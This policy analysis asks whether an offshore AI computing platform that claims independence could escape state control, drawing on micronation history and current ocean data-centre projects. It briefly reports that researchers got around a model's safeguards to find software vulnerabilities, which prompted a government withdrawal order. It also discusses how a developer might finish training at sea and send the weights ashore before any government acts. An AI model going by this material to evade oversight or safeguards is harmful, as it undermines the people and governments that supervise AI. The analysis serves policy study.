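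Hobbs and Williams (2021) go further in *State Responses*, a chapter of their book, writing that in all circumstances states deny a micronation's legal personality and keep any encounter within domestic law. States did deny legal personality to all the ventures at sea, but the claim about domestic law fits less well. Tonga had no law in force on the Minerva reefs until it annexed them, and the Dutch had to pass a new act before they could raid REM Island.

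The word "violent" can also mislead, because two of the examples in *Micronations*, Minerva and the Phuket house, were empty when the state's forces arrived. The article does not count how many governments chose each response, so it shows the range of responses but not which are typical.

### How much can six cases prove?

None of the six ventures secured a legal position outside state authority. Suppose that each had the same chance of success, p, and that the results were independent of one another. The chance of six failures in a row would then be (1 − p)^6. Setting this equal to 5% gives the 95% upper bound on the success rate:

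p = 1 − 0.05^(1/6) ≈ 0.39

If ventures like these succeeded 39% of the time, six in a row would still fail about one time in 20. On this evidence alone, a founder could reasonably hope for a one-in-three chance of success.

The bound also depends on the definitions of a case and a success. REM Island and the Phuket house never declared a country, and excluding them raises the bound to 53%. If lasting occupation counts as success, Sealand is one success in six cases, and the bound becomes about 58%.

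Mises Wire's *Micronations in International Law*, a review published by a libertarian institute, says that Hobbs and Williams's book identified about 135 micronations with territory and that none has become a recognised state. Applying the same formula to 135 failures lowers the upper bound to about 2%. But this is weak evidence about the chances of someone who seriously tries to found a state, because many of those founders were protesting, joking or selling souvenirs.

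Neither group is a random sample, which is a bigger problem than the groups' small size. People remember the Phuket seastead because a navy removed it and its owners faced a charge punishable by death. A family living quietly on an unregistered barge would attract no reporters and would probably not call its home a seastead. The best-known cases therefore make state force look more likely than it is.

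Other ventures are missing because they failed before any state had to remove them. Menefee collects several:

- **New Atlantis**, which Ernest Hemingway's brother Leicester founded on a bamboo platform six miles off Jamaica. A storm destroyed it.
- **Abalonia**, whose promoters tried to sink a concrete troopship in shallow water on the Cortes Bank as the base of a new country. A mooring line broke and the ship dragged into deeper water. The government threatened to prosecute them for creating a hazard to shipping.
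- **The Kingdom of Humanity**, which claimed islets in the South China Sea. Most of its founders drowned in a typhoon in 1972.

Including these would raise the failure rate but lower the share of failures that governments caused. The six cases were also not fully independent. REM Island and the British forts, for instance, were part of the same pirate radio boom, and governments watched how their neighbours dealt with it.

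Governments stopped five of the ventures, all in much the same way. In each case, a government decided that stopping the venture was worth the effort, found a legal ground and acted, and no other state objected. Letters, statutes and court records document most of these steps, so the argument can rest on this shared process, which is stronger evidence than the number of failures.

The strength of a state's legal case made surprisingly little difference. Thailand had a good case for controlling the house off Phuket, while Tonga's title to Minerva was doubtful. Italy's highest administrative court, the Council of State, ruled on Rose Island on 14 November 1969, nine months after the navy had blown it up. (*Micronations* puts the demolition after the ruling, but the dates contradict this.) The builders argued that the 1958 Convention on the High Seas gave individuals as well as states the right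 to use the open sea. The court held that the convention gave rights only to states, and that Italy had a duty to stop its own citizens from obstructing other countries' use of the sea.

This account comes from the same few cases it explains, so it could have been fitted to them afterwards. But it would be shown to be wrong if governments repeatedly left such ventures alone despite having a strong reason and an easy way to act. Sealand does not count against it, because British officials wrote in 1968 that they had no pressing reason to evict Bates.

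Founders might most plausibly change the outcome by gaining the support of a state. Mises Wire argues that the United States could help micronations by recognising some of them, particularly where its allies would not object. Recognition by a powerful state would make it much riskier for other states to remove a micronation. But the United States did not support the Americans behind the Florida, Minerva or Phuket ventures, so its record offers founders little encouragement.

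## Do today's offshore computing projects claim independence?

No company building a computing platform at sea is known to claim independence from states. The builders mostly want electricity, cooling water and sites without neighbours, because data centres on land face power shortages and local opposition. More than 500 new data centre projects in the United States faced restrictions by August 2026, according to *马斯克上天之后，AI算力又瞄准了大海* (袁, 2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu. Only two proposals are openly meant to escape the law. Palmer Luckey's SLAB is meant to escape state and local rules, and Del Complex's sovereign barges were probably an artwork.

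Reason's *Should data centers go seasteading?* (2026) argues that a data centre would not count as a seastead even in international waters, because it would need a cable to shore and the company running it would still answer to its home country. Several newer designs use satellites instead of a cable, but all belong to companies with a home country.

### Platforms near the coast

Microsoft tried the seabed first, sinking a sealed container with 864 servers near Scotland's Orkney Islands in 2018. Over two years, the servers failed at about one-eighth the rate of comparable servers on land. Microsoft ended the project in 2024 without saying why. Nir Kshetri, a management professor quoted in Reason, points to outside analyses that mention environmental permits and the need to replace equipment faster. If those analyses are right, putting the servers under water added permit requirements instead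 of avoiding them.

China is trying to commercialise undersea data centres. 袁 reported in August 2026 that one at Lingang, a coastal district of Shanghai, was due to start operating that year. China is sovereign over its coastal waters, so Chinese law applies to the servers there as fully as it does to servers on land.

Samsung Heavy Industries, a South Korean shipbuilder, has designed a 50-megawatt floating data centre, and its partner Mousterian offers it a way into the American market. The design has approval in principle from the American Bureau of Shipping, according to *Disaggregated Offshore Compute Outpaces Integrated Providers*, a note from the investment research firm Sacra. This means that the Bureau, a private classification society that checks whether ships are soundly designed and built, sees no basic obstacle in the design. The owner would still have to register the vessel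 and get permission to moor it. Chernicoff reports in *Floating Data Centers Move Toward Infrastructure Scale* (2026) that other companies' plans range from 30-megawatt barges to 200-megawatt concepts.

Other projects stay just as close to land. TechSpot's *The race to build AI data centers at sea faces rough waters* (2026) describes a plan by the Japanese shipping company Mitsui O.S.K. Lines to moor a ship full of servers in port. DeepGreen Holdings, of Massachusetts, has applied for federal permits only to study tidal-powered centres on the seabed off Maine and Alaska. Marine Link reports that a floating data centre has run for several years at Stockton, an inland port in California.

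None of these companies is pursuing any of the seasteaders' three aims. They accept the coastal state's authority and, as far as is known, have not asked it for special rules.

### Mocean Energy

Mocean Energy, a Scottish company, wants to go further out. In July 2026 it announced plans to put AI servers on floats powered by waves and sunlight, cooled by the sea and linked to land by satellite. Bryson Robertson, who directs an energy institute at the University of Victoria in Canada, says a subsea cable can use up a project's budget before the technology is proven. Using the electricity on board avoids the cost of a cable.

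Mocean's evidence so far is a 13-month sea trial that ended in spring 2024. The trial unit kept generating in waves as high as 40 feet, but it produced only about 10 kilowatts, and less in small seas. The company now wants 500 kilowatts from each unit, 50 times as much, and clusters of up to 100 megawatts off Western Europe, the American west coast, Chile and Western Australia. Its chief executive, Cameron McNatt, aims for one gigawatt within five years, which would take 2,000 of the 500-kilowatt units.

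McNatt told The Wall Street Journal that the floats "would basically be invisible" from land, to reassure coastal residents who might object to the view. A cluster within 200 nautical miles of a country's coast would still need that country's consent.

### Panthalassa

Panthalassa, of Portland, Oregon, is the best-funded company planning to compute in the deep ocean. In May 2026 it announced a $140 million funding round led by Peter Thiel, whose pledge had launched the Seasteading Institute. Over the summer it sought another $225 million at a valuation of about $2 billion, roughly double its valuation in May. By November it had raised more than $300 million that year, according to OPB's *Vancouver gets a factory for floating wave-energy data centers* (2026).

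Panthalassa and seasteading have both had Thiel as an investor, but this is weak evidence that they share a political aim. When the company announced the round, Thiel said, "Panthalassa has opened the ocean frontier." But Rogelberg, in *Peter Thiel is leading investment in an ocean data center* (2026), notes that Thiel seems to have lost faith in seasteading as a near-term prospect. His venture fund first backed Panthalassa in 2018, when it was a wave-energy company.

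Each vessel, which the company calls a node, is a steel sphere on top of a long tube. As waves move the node, seawater rises through the tube into a reservoir and then drives a turbine. The electricity runs computers in a sealed compartment cooled by the sea, and a satellite link carries the results ashore. The hull is shaped so that waves also push it along, and it can steer without an engine or propeller. TBPN Digest's *Panthalassa is building ocean-based energy platforms to power distributed AI compute* (2025), a summary of an interview with the chief executive, Garth Sheldon-Coulson, adds that nodes are meant to sail back by themselves when their computers need replacing.

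The company launched prototypes in 2021 and 2024. The next, Ocean-3, is 170 feet long and generates about 30 kilowatts. The Jerusalem Post's *Floating power plant, AI data center to launch off Washington coast*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that by early December 2026 Ocean-3 had reached its last stop before heading out to sea off Washington State. Ocean-4, planned for 2027 as the first commercial model, should generate about 200 kilowatts, the bottom of the range of 200 kilowatts to one megawatt that TBPN Digest gave in 2025. On 6 November the company opened a factory in Vancouver, Washington, to build nodes on an assembly line.

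Fortune, OPB and The Jerusalem Post do not report which flag the vessels fly, or anything the company has said about jurisdiction.

Its supporters do talk about avoiding permits. The Jerusalem Post reports that Ocean-3 needs no permitting because nothing ties it to the seabed. The investment firm Space Capital writes of nodes in international waters with "no land-based constraints". Clay Dumas, an investor in the company, told The Wall Street Journal that growth would depend on building a bigger factory rather than on land, permits or a grid connection. This is mild regulatory avoidance, aimed at planning offices and electricity companies.

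The claim about permits is also only partly right. The company says its nodes will work hundreds of miles from shore, and the EEZ ends about 230 statute miles out, so a node could be inside or outside it. Inside the zone, Article 56 of UNCLOS gives the coastal state sovereign rights over economic activities such as "the production of energy from the water, currents and winds", and it makes no exception for unanchored machines. Panthalassa could reply that a ship running its own computers on wave power is no more an energy producer than a sailing ship is, but that argument would be harder to defend for a vessel that stays in the zone to turn waves into computing for sale.

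Beyond the exclusive economic zone (EEZ), no coastal state issues permits for a drifting vessel, though the vessel still needs a flag. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Compute on the High Seas* (2026) describes the southern Pacific, where strong winds drive waves almost constantly, as the kind of place that has the energy the nodes need. Much of that ocean lies outside every EEZ, so the claim that no permit is needed would be strongest there.

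The United States could regulate Panthalassa wherever its vessels went. In *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2026) examined 775 data centre projects outside the United States and found that American companies operate 18% of them, representing 48% of the total investment value. This gives the US government legal authority over computers in other countries. The figures are rough because the researchers could not identify an operator for about half of the projects. They also warn that legal authority brings control only if a government can enforce it or the company cooperates. Enforcement against Panthalassa should be easy because its managers and factory are in Oregon and Washington.

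### SLAB

Palmer Luckey founded the virtual-reality company Oculus, sold it to Facebook in 2014 and later co-founded the weapons maker Anduril. On 17 November 2026 he wrote on X that he had used some of the Oculus money to develop "a seastead called SLAB with a 1,000 year design life". He said that he and a few friends had funded it at a $1 billion valuation in 2017 and had recently put in more, and that it "still has a long way to go".

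Fox and Lion's *Palmer Luckey reveals SLAB seastead for U.S. industry* (2026) quotes Luckey's aim of making SLAB "cheaper than land and absent state/local laws" that he thinks cripple industries such as metal processing, medical research, oil refining and chemical engineering. Luckey said he was speaking up because journalists were about to call SLAB his "new floating AI datacenter project", a label he rejected. His list of industries does not mention computing, though it ends with "and more".

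Some press reports went well beyond this. The headline of TechSpot's *Palmer Luckey plans to build a sovereign city at sea* (2026) adds that the city would be free from US laws, and Dent's *Palmer Luckey says his SLAB seastead is ‘way cooler’* (2026) describes it as acting as a "lawless city state". But Americans normally use "state/local" to mean the laws of places like California and Los Angeles, as opposed to federal law. Luckey also called SLAB "the one project explicitly designed to make America stronger", which would be an odd way to describe a project meant to become independent of the United States.

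Read literally, his aim does not require a new country. The waters of most American coastal states end three nautical miles out, and beyond that line the federal government is in charge. However, the Outer Continental Shelf Lands Act of 1953 applies the neighbouring state's laws as federal law to installations attached to the seabed, where those laws do not conflict with federal ones. A free-floating platform would have a better chance of avoiding the state's laws. Under an American flag it would still be subject to federal law, which also regulates refineries, chemical plants and medical research.

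Luckey may want more than that. He also called SLAB "a relief valve for ill considered or outdated rules and regulations", which could include federal ones. The remarks that Fox and Lion reported don't mention a site, a flag or an agreement with a government. On present evidence, SLAB is a more ambitious case of regulatory avoidance than Panthalassa.

### Del Complex

Only Del Complex, which presented itself as an American technology company, openly claimed sovereignty. On 31 October 2023, a day after President Biden signed an executive order on AI, it announced the BlueSea Frontier Compute Cluster, a series of barges on the high seas with 10,000 graphics processors (GPUs) each. It said the barges would escape what it called "arcane" American and European rules on AI, "operate as sovereign nation States" (as quoted by McDonough Monroy) and meet the Montevideo criteria for statehood.

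Press reports widely described Del Complex as an art project, and there is no sign that anyone built a barge. McDonough Monroy treated it as a real company and advised it to register in a country sympathetic to its ethos. That would have meant giving up its claim to statehood and operating under that country's flag.

The plan also makes little sense as engineering. The barges were to carry solar panels. If each processor drew about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the rest of the server, a barge with 10,000 processors would need 14 megawatts. Good panels produce about 200 watts per square metre in full sun, so the barge would need 70,000 square metres of them, about ten football pitches, and several times that to keep running at night.

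A barge would also have had little regulation to escape. Biden's order required companies to report computing clusters capable of 10^20 operations per second. The best processors of 2023 managed about 10^15 each, so a barge with 10,000 of them would have reached 10^19, a tenth of the threshold. The order also covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, which the barge could have passed after about four months at full theoretical speed. But President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

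### How many vessels would a large computer take?

A platform's size affects how much governments would care about it. Developers now plan the largest AI sites on land in gigawatts. OpenAI's partners, for example, designed the campus at Abilene, Texas, for about 1.2 gigawatts. The table shows how many units of each design it would take to match that figure, and how many to reach 100 megawatts.

| Design | Power of each unit | Units for 100 MW | Units for 1.2 GW |
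|---|---|---|---|
| Panthalassa's Ocean-3 | 30 kW | 3,334 | 40,000 |
| Panthalassa's Ocean-4 | 200 kW | 500 | 6,000 |
| Mocean's planned unit | 500 kW | 200 | 2,400 |
| Panthalassa's upper figure from 2025 | 1 MW | 100 | 1,200 |
| Samsung Heavy's floating centre | 50 MW | 2 | 24 |

Even 500 vessels could not work as one 100-megawatt computer, because they could exchange data only by satellite. That hardly matters for answering users' questions, because each vessel carries a copy of the AI model and does not need to communicate with the others, and a question and its answer come to a few kilobytes of text. If one vessel fails, another can take the next question. TBPN Digest reports that Panthalassa is aiming at this market, which it calls "cheap token throughput" (a token is a short piece of text).

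In training a large model, by contrast, each group of processors works through its own share of the data and calculates small corrections to the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour. In the standard method, all the groups combine their corrections before any of them takes the next step. For a model with 100 billion parameters, at two bytes each, one set of corrections comes to 200 gigabytes. A satellite link that sent 200 megabits per second would need 8,000 seconds, or more than two hours, to transmit it. Sending the corrections for a run of 100,000 steps would take 25 years. Cables inside a data centre cut each exchange to seconds or less.

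Some training methods let each group train alone for hundreds of steps before it compares results with the others. Exchanging corrections every 500 steps would cut those 25 years to less than three weeks. But each vessel would have to hold and train the whole model on its own few hundred processors, and the final model may be somewhat worse for the same amount of computing. Satellite links therefore make training at sea slow and awkward, but they don't rule it out.

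A developer who wanted to train a leading model offshore would do better with a few large barges joined by cable. But Sacra describes such designs as powered by the grid or by wind. Connecting to the grid, or in practice to most offshore wind farms, would keep the barges in waters where a coastal state decides who may moor.

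## What would happen to a computing platform that claimed independence?

Suppose a company builds a 100-megawatt platform from several barges joined by cable, with its own generators and enough processors to train a large AI model. On its first day at sea, the company announces that the platform belongs to no state. Nobody has built anything like this. It would have about four times the capacity of the 24-megawatt undersea project at Shanghai described in Data Center Frontier's *Innovations in Offshore Data Centers*. At the 1.4 kilowatts per processor assumed for Del Complex's barges, it would hold about 71,000 processors.

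The law that would apply to the platform is fairly clear in most places, but we can only infer what governments would do with it, and how soon, from a handful of older cases.

### Four versions of the platform

| Version | State best placed to act | Likely means (inferred) | How soon (inferred) | Closest past case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In an EEZ without permission | The coastal state | Order to leave, then a tow | Within weeks, or before mooring | Phuket seastead |
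| On the high seas with no flag | The owners' home state, or another naval power with a grievance | Boarding, possibly seizure | Weeks to months | REM Island |
| On the high seas under a permissive flag | The flag state | Removal from the register, under pressure from other states | Days if the flag state gives way, otherwise possibly years | Radio Caroline |
| With a government as open sponsor | The sponsor | Withdrawal of support | Whenever the sponsor changes its mind | None, though Próspera is similar in part |

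Inside an exclusive economic zone (EEZ), the coastal state would have a strong case, because a commercial computing platform plainly has an economic purpose. Several barges would take more work to remove than the Phuket cabin, but ocean-going tugs routinely tow barges. Distance from shore within the zone would not protect the owners either. In February 2026 India seized three tankers in its EEZ, about 100 nautical miles west of Mumbai, according to the National Maritime Foundation. A small island state might have to borrow ships from a neighbour. It might also prefer to charge the platform rent and let it stay if it gave up its claim to independence.

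On the high seas, a navy could easily justify boarding an unflagged barge that counted as a ship, but it would be harder to justify keeping it. On 13 November 2026, European Union forces boarded the tanker Midag in the Mediterranean, found that it was flying a false flag and let it sail on, according to The Insider's *EU forces board Russian “shadow fleet” tanker* (2026). Britain, by contrast, still holds the Smyrtos. REM Island is the closest older case because no state had authorised it and none objected when the Dutch raided it, though they had to pass a law first. A government today could begin by boarding the platform, and would probably look for a domestic law that let it seize the equipment.

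A valid flag would protect the owners better than moving the platform another hundred miles offshore. Article 110 allows a warship to board a foreign vessel on any of five suspicions, according to the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank: piracy, slave trading, unauthorised broadcasting, statelessness and a false claim of nationality. Running computers is not among them. Lax supervision by the flag state does not justify boarding either, according to *Interceptions in the high seas*, a commentary from UiT The Arctic University of Norway. Frequent changes of flag may still arouse suspicion. The Smyrtos had changed its flag several times since Britain sanctioned it in July 2025, as Duane Morris' *UK* (2026) recounts.

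Claiming independence would undermine this protection. A company that flies a country's flag accepts that country's authority, so it cannot consistently claim that its vessel belongs to no state. The claim would also give the flag state a good excuse to strike the vessel off its register, as Panama did with the Jin Hui.

A government that openly sponsored the platform could lawfully place it on the high seas, since Article 87 gives states the freedom to build there. The platform would then be independent of every state except its sponsor. No venture in the record had such a sponsor. The nearest recent test involved a tanker, the Bella 1. Its crew resisted an American boarding on 20 December 2025 and fled into the Atlantic, according to RUSI's *US Boarding Russian-Flagged Oil Tanker Breaks Precedent*. By 31 December the ship appeared to have registered in Russia, and Russia asked the United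 States to stop pursuing it. American forces boarded it anyway on 7 January. Just Security reports that the White House said the ship was "deemed stateless" because it had flown a false flag.

Russia's protest failed, but the registration was only about a week old and came after the chase had begun. A sponsor that registered the platform from the start and kept a warship nearby would be much harder to ignore. China, for example, still holds the island it built on Mischief Reef despite losing the legal case.

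### What a state can reach without a ship

Most of what the platform needs comes from people and companies on land, and a fine or an arrest warrant costs much less than a naval operation.

The owners and staff would have nationalities even if the platform had none. Richardson and colleagues call the companies that run data centres potential "jurisdictional hooks" for their home governments, because the companies could keep records of how customers use the processors, check AI developers' promises and enforce rules. In the researchers' sample of projects outside the United States, American companies operated 56% of the AI projects by value and had some role, such as supplying equipment or money, in 93%.

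The researchers estimate that the United States may have a legal hold on about 76% of the world's computing capacity: the 54% on American soil, plus 48% of the capacity elsewhere. The estimate is rough, partly because they had little information on China. A legal hold also does not guarantee that an operator will obey. The platform's founders could look for an operator from a country that did not object to them, but that country's government might later change its mind.

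Governments could stop the processors more easily before launch than afterwards. Richardson and colleagues found that every AI project that disclosed its chips used American-designed processors. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) treats chips as a strong point of control because a few companies control the supply.

American export rules also cover some chips made entirely abroad with American technology, as Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026) explains. Nobody may finance, transport or service a controlled chip if they know that a sale has broken the rules or is about to. "Knowing" includes having good reason to know, and in July 2025 the government imposed a $140 million penalty on one exporter on that basis. Officials tell sellers to be wary if they cannot find out where the chips will go, and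 to look more closely at any data centre above 10 megawatts, a tenth of the size the platform would be.

Many of these rules depend on the customer's country, so it is unclear how officials would treat a customer that claimed to have none. A cautious seller would probably wait for a licence. Once the processors were aboard, officials could use the rules to block repairs and replacements, but not to switch the processors off. A Chinese sponsor could avoid some of these controls by supplying Chinese chips.

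The platform would also need about 450 tonnes of fuel a day to supply 100 megawatts, if its generators turned 45% of the fuel's energy into electricity. Ship & Bunker, a marine fuel news site, listed an average price of $1,317 a tonne across 20 ports in early December 2026. At that price, the platform would spend about $216 million a year on fuel. It would need a 40,000-tonne delivery by tanker every three months, and a government could put pressure on the tanker's owner, its insurer or, in most cases, the country where it is registered. Wave power would avoid the deliveries, but current designs would spread the processors over hundreds of small vessels.

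A government with authority over a cable or satellite company could also order it to disconnect the platform. Opderbeck (2026) notes that a small number of private companies, including Google, Microsoft and Meta, own nearly all undersea cables. JURIST's *Orbital data centers and the legal vacuum threatening AI governance* (2026) warns that courts could not seize servers in orbit. But the servers' owners would still be on the ground, and if the servers were at sea, a navy could reach them too.

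Finally, a government could forbid its banks and companies from paying the platform, much as European governments banned advertising on the radio ships. That would hurt a business that rented out computing, but not a developer that only wanted to train its own model.

### How the United States withdrew two models by letter

In June 2026 the US government acted quickly against Anthropic, an American AI developer, without sending anyone to its servers. The company had released two models on 9 June. Claude Fable 5 was for the public, while Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, went only to a few trusted partners. Researchers at Amazon then got around some of Fable's safeguards and used the model to identify software vulnerabilities.

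At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign national, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably tell which users were foreign, so within hours it withdrew both models for everyone (Rozenshtein, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, 2026). The government lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the technique in over 99% of cases. Public access to Fable resumed the next day (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026).

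The order's legal basis was questionable. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that the department had never before treated the use of a model over the internet as an export, and that three of its advisory opinions on cloud software supported the opposite view. The Harvard Law Review adds that one of the rules the department cited concerns military intelligence in certain countries, such as Russia and China, whereas the order covered foreigners from every country. A customer with employees in Canada sued, but the models had gone offline long before a court could consider these questions.

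The order also affected other developers. On 26 June, at the government's request, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners. Adam Conner argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress, that OpenAI had taken note of what happened to Anthropic. In his October 2026 Lawfare article *The Many Open Questions*, he pointed out that the government had still not published its framework for such releases, so outsiders did not know which models it covered.

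The order applied to Anthropic as a company, so moving its servers to the high seas would not have exempted it. Anthropic obeyed because it had offices, staff and customers in the United States and wanted to keep them. A company that had gone to sea to escape American law might instead leave its servers running and wait to see whether anyone came to enforce the order.

The letter also stopped a service without taking the models away from Anthropic, and the restriction lasted less than three weeks. Cody (2026), in *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold*, argues that it was hard to sustain while similar capabilities were available elsewhere. The same problem would limit what a government gained by closing a single platform.

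### Where the old cases may mislead

None of the earlier ventures had so much money at stake. If each processor cost $30,000, the platform's processors alone would be worth more than $2 billion, and its owners could hire lawyers and lobbyists to protect them. Próspera has survived the loss of its host government's support partly because its investors could bring a large claim, but a platform that rejected every state's authority would have no promises from a state to enforce. A project this large would also involve lenders and insurers, who set their own conditions. The Satoshi never opened because its owners could not insure it, and a bank would be even more reluctant to lend against a vessel that no court recognised.

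A computing platform would also need few residents, which would make it easier to remove, though it might avoid the quarrels and shortages that troubled other ventures. British officials hesitated over Sealand because an armed family lived there, whereas the Tongans and the Thais found nobody in their way. Del Complex seems to have thought of this, since its plan included a permanent population and a private security force to counter "kinetic threats", according to Tom's Hardware's *Del Complex Proposes Floating AI Data Centers in the Ocean*. Armed guards might deter a small coastguard, but they would also give a large navy more reason to intervene.

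Even without a crew, the platform would still depend on facilities on land. *Exercising Flag State Jurisdiction over Land Based Remote Operation Centres*, a paper from the German Aerospace Center, explains that crewless ships need control centres ashore to oversee or steer them. Police could enter such a centre without going to sea.

A sensible owner might not declare independence at all. REM Island's owners made no declaration and still lost their station, because the government objected to their broadcasts. But states would probably leave a less provocative business alone if it claimed nothing. Thousands of ships operate under permissive flags and light rules without interference from navies. The history of micronations is therefore a poor guide to companies such as Panthalassa, which have not claimed independence. These ships are not a precedent for independence, however, because they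 are protected by a state whose authority they accept.

The platform might matter to a powerful state in a way that no reef or radio ship did. That could lead a state to protect it, but it could equally lead a government to seek control of it, as the June order suggests. Britain left Sealand alone because it was unimportant, which would not be true of a platform that trained leading AI models.

Offshore radio is the most encouraging precedent for a platform's owners, since Veronica and Caroline both lasted for years. But radio listeners needed only a receiver, and governments could not easily tell who was tuning in. A computing platform's customers would have to send it data and pay it, and both would leave records. The radio ships were also cheap to supply. A much smaller platform with a secretive owner might last as long as Caroline did, but 100 megawatts of generators would be hard to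 supply in secret.

### Could a state act in time?

A government could remove the platform too late to stop it from training the model that worried the government. In earlier cases, the Netherlands, Italy, Tonga and Thailand took about 8 to 21 weeks to act.

*Apertus* (2025) gives unusually full figures for a large training run on a Swiss supercomputer. It estimates that training the version with 70 billion parameters would take about 90 days on 4,096 processors. The platform would have 17 times as many processors, so it could do the same work in about five days if speed rose in proportion.

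A run of 10^26 operations, the threshold in President Biden's order, would be about 15 times as large. Scaling up from Apertus gives:

90 days × (4,096 ÷ 71,000) × (10^26 ÷ 6.74 × 10^24) ≈ 77 days

That is 11 weeks. Newer processors would shorten it, while breakdowns and the difficulty of coordinating so many machines would lengthen it.

The most advanced models have taken even longer to train. Epoch AI, a research group, found that training times for the largest language models have grown by about 1.4 times a year since 2020. It estimates that the longest worthwhile run is 8.6 months, because a developer who started later could use better chips and methods. Its central estimate is that training times will reach that limit in May 2027, though this could happen as late as 2029. On the same trend, a run in December 2026 would take about seven and a half months, or 32 weeks.

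| Training run | Time needed | If the state acts after 8 weeks | If the state acts after 21 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same size as Apertus, on the platform | 5 days | Too late | Too late |
| 10^26 operations, on the platform | 11 weeks | In time | Too late |
| Leading model, on Epoch AI's trend | 32 weeks | In time | In time |

The comparison counts the government's response time from the start of training, but the government would probably have more warning. A shipyard would need many months to build the barges, and somebody would have to order 71,000 processors. Denain and Wu (2026) also explain in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that the final training run is only the last step in developing a model. Before it, companies run experiments, generate data and train models that they never release. But a developer could do all this on land and go to sea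 only for the final run.

Governments can also act faster than they did in the older cases. American forces boarded the Bella 1 18 days after their first attempt, despite a chase across the Atlantic, and the order to Anthropic took effect within hours. Whether a government moved that fast against a platform would depend on how soon it understood what the platform was doing.

Seizing the platform might also achieve less than the raid on REM Island did. The Dutch police stopped the broadcasts by disabling the transmitter, but a trained model is a file its owners can copy. A satellite link too slow for training could still send a finished model of 100 billion parameters ashore in a little over two hours, and a technician could carry it off on a small drive. Developers save copies during training, so they could send a partly trained model ashore before the navy arrived.

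*How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) points out that once a developer publishes a model's weights (its parameters), it can no longer control who uses them. A government would have the same difficulty, but it would still have some influence over large-scale use, because serving millions of people takes many processors, and nearly all of those are on land.

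### How far the record supports a prediction

| Claim | Support | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Declaring independence would not win the platform recognition | Strong | No venture at sea gained it from an established state, including Sealand after nearly 60 years |
| A capable coastal state that objected could remove an unauthorised platform from its EEZ | Strong | The law is clear, and Thailand did so |
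| No other state would defend a platform that lacked both a flag and a sponsor | Strong | None defended REM Island, the Minervans or the Phuket couple |
| A state would seize an unflagged platform on the high seas, and not just board it | Weak | Navies have kept some stateless tankers and released others |
| Pressure on owners and suppliers would close a platform with a valid flag | Weak | It closed most British radio ships quickly, but Caroline continued for another 23 years |
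| A government would act within 8 to 21 weeks | Weak | The range comes from four cases, and the starting dates are debatable |
| A government would act before the platform finished training a model | None | No earlier venture produced anything that its owners could copy and send away in hours |
| A powerful sponsor could not keep the platform safe from other states | None | No venture had such a sponsor |
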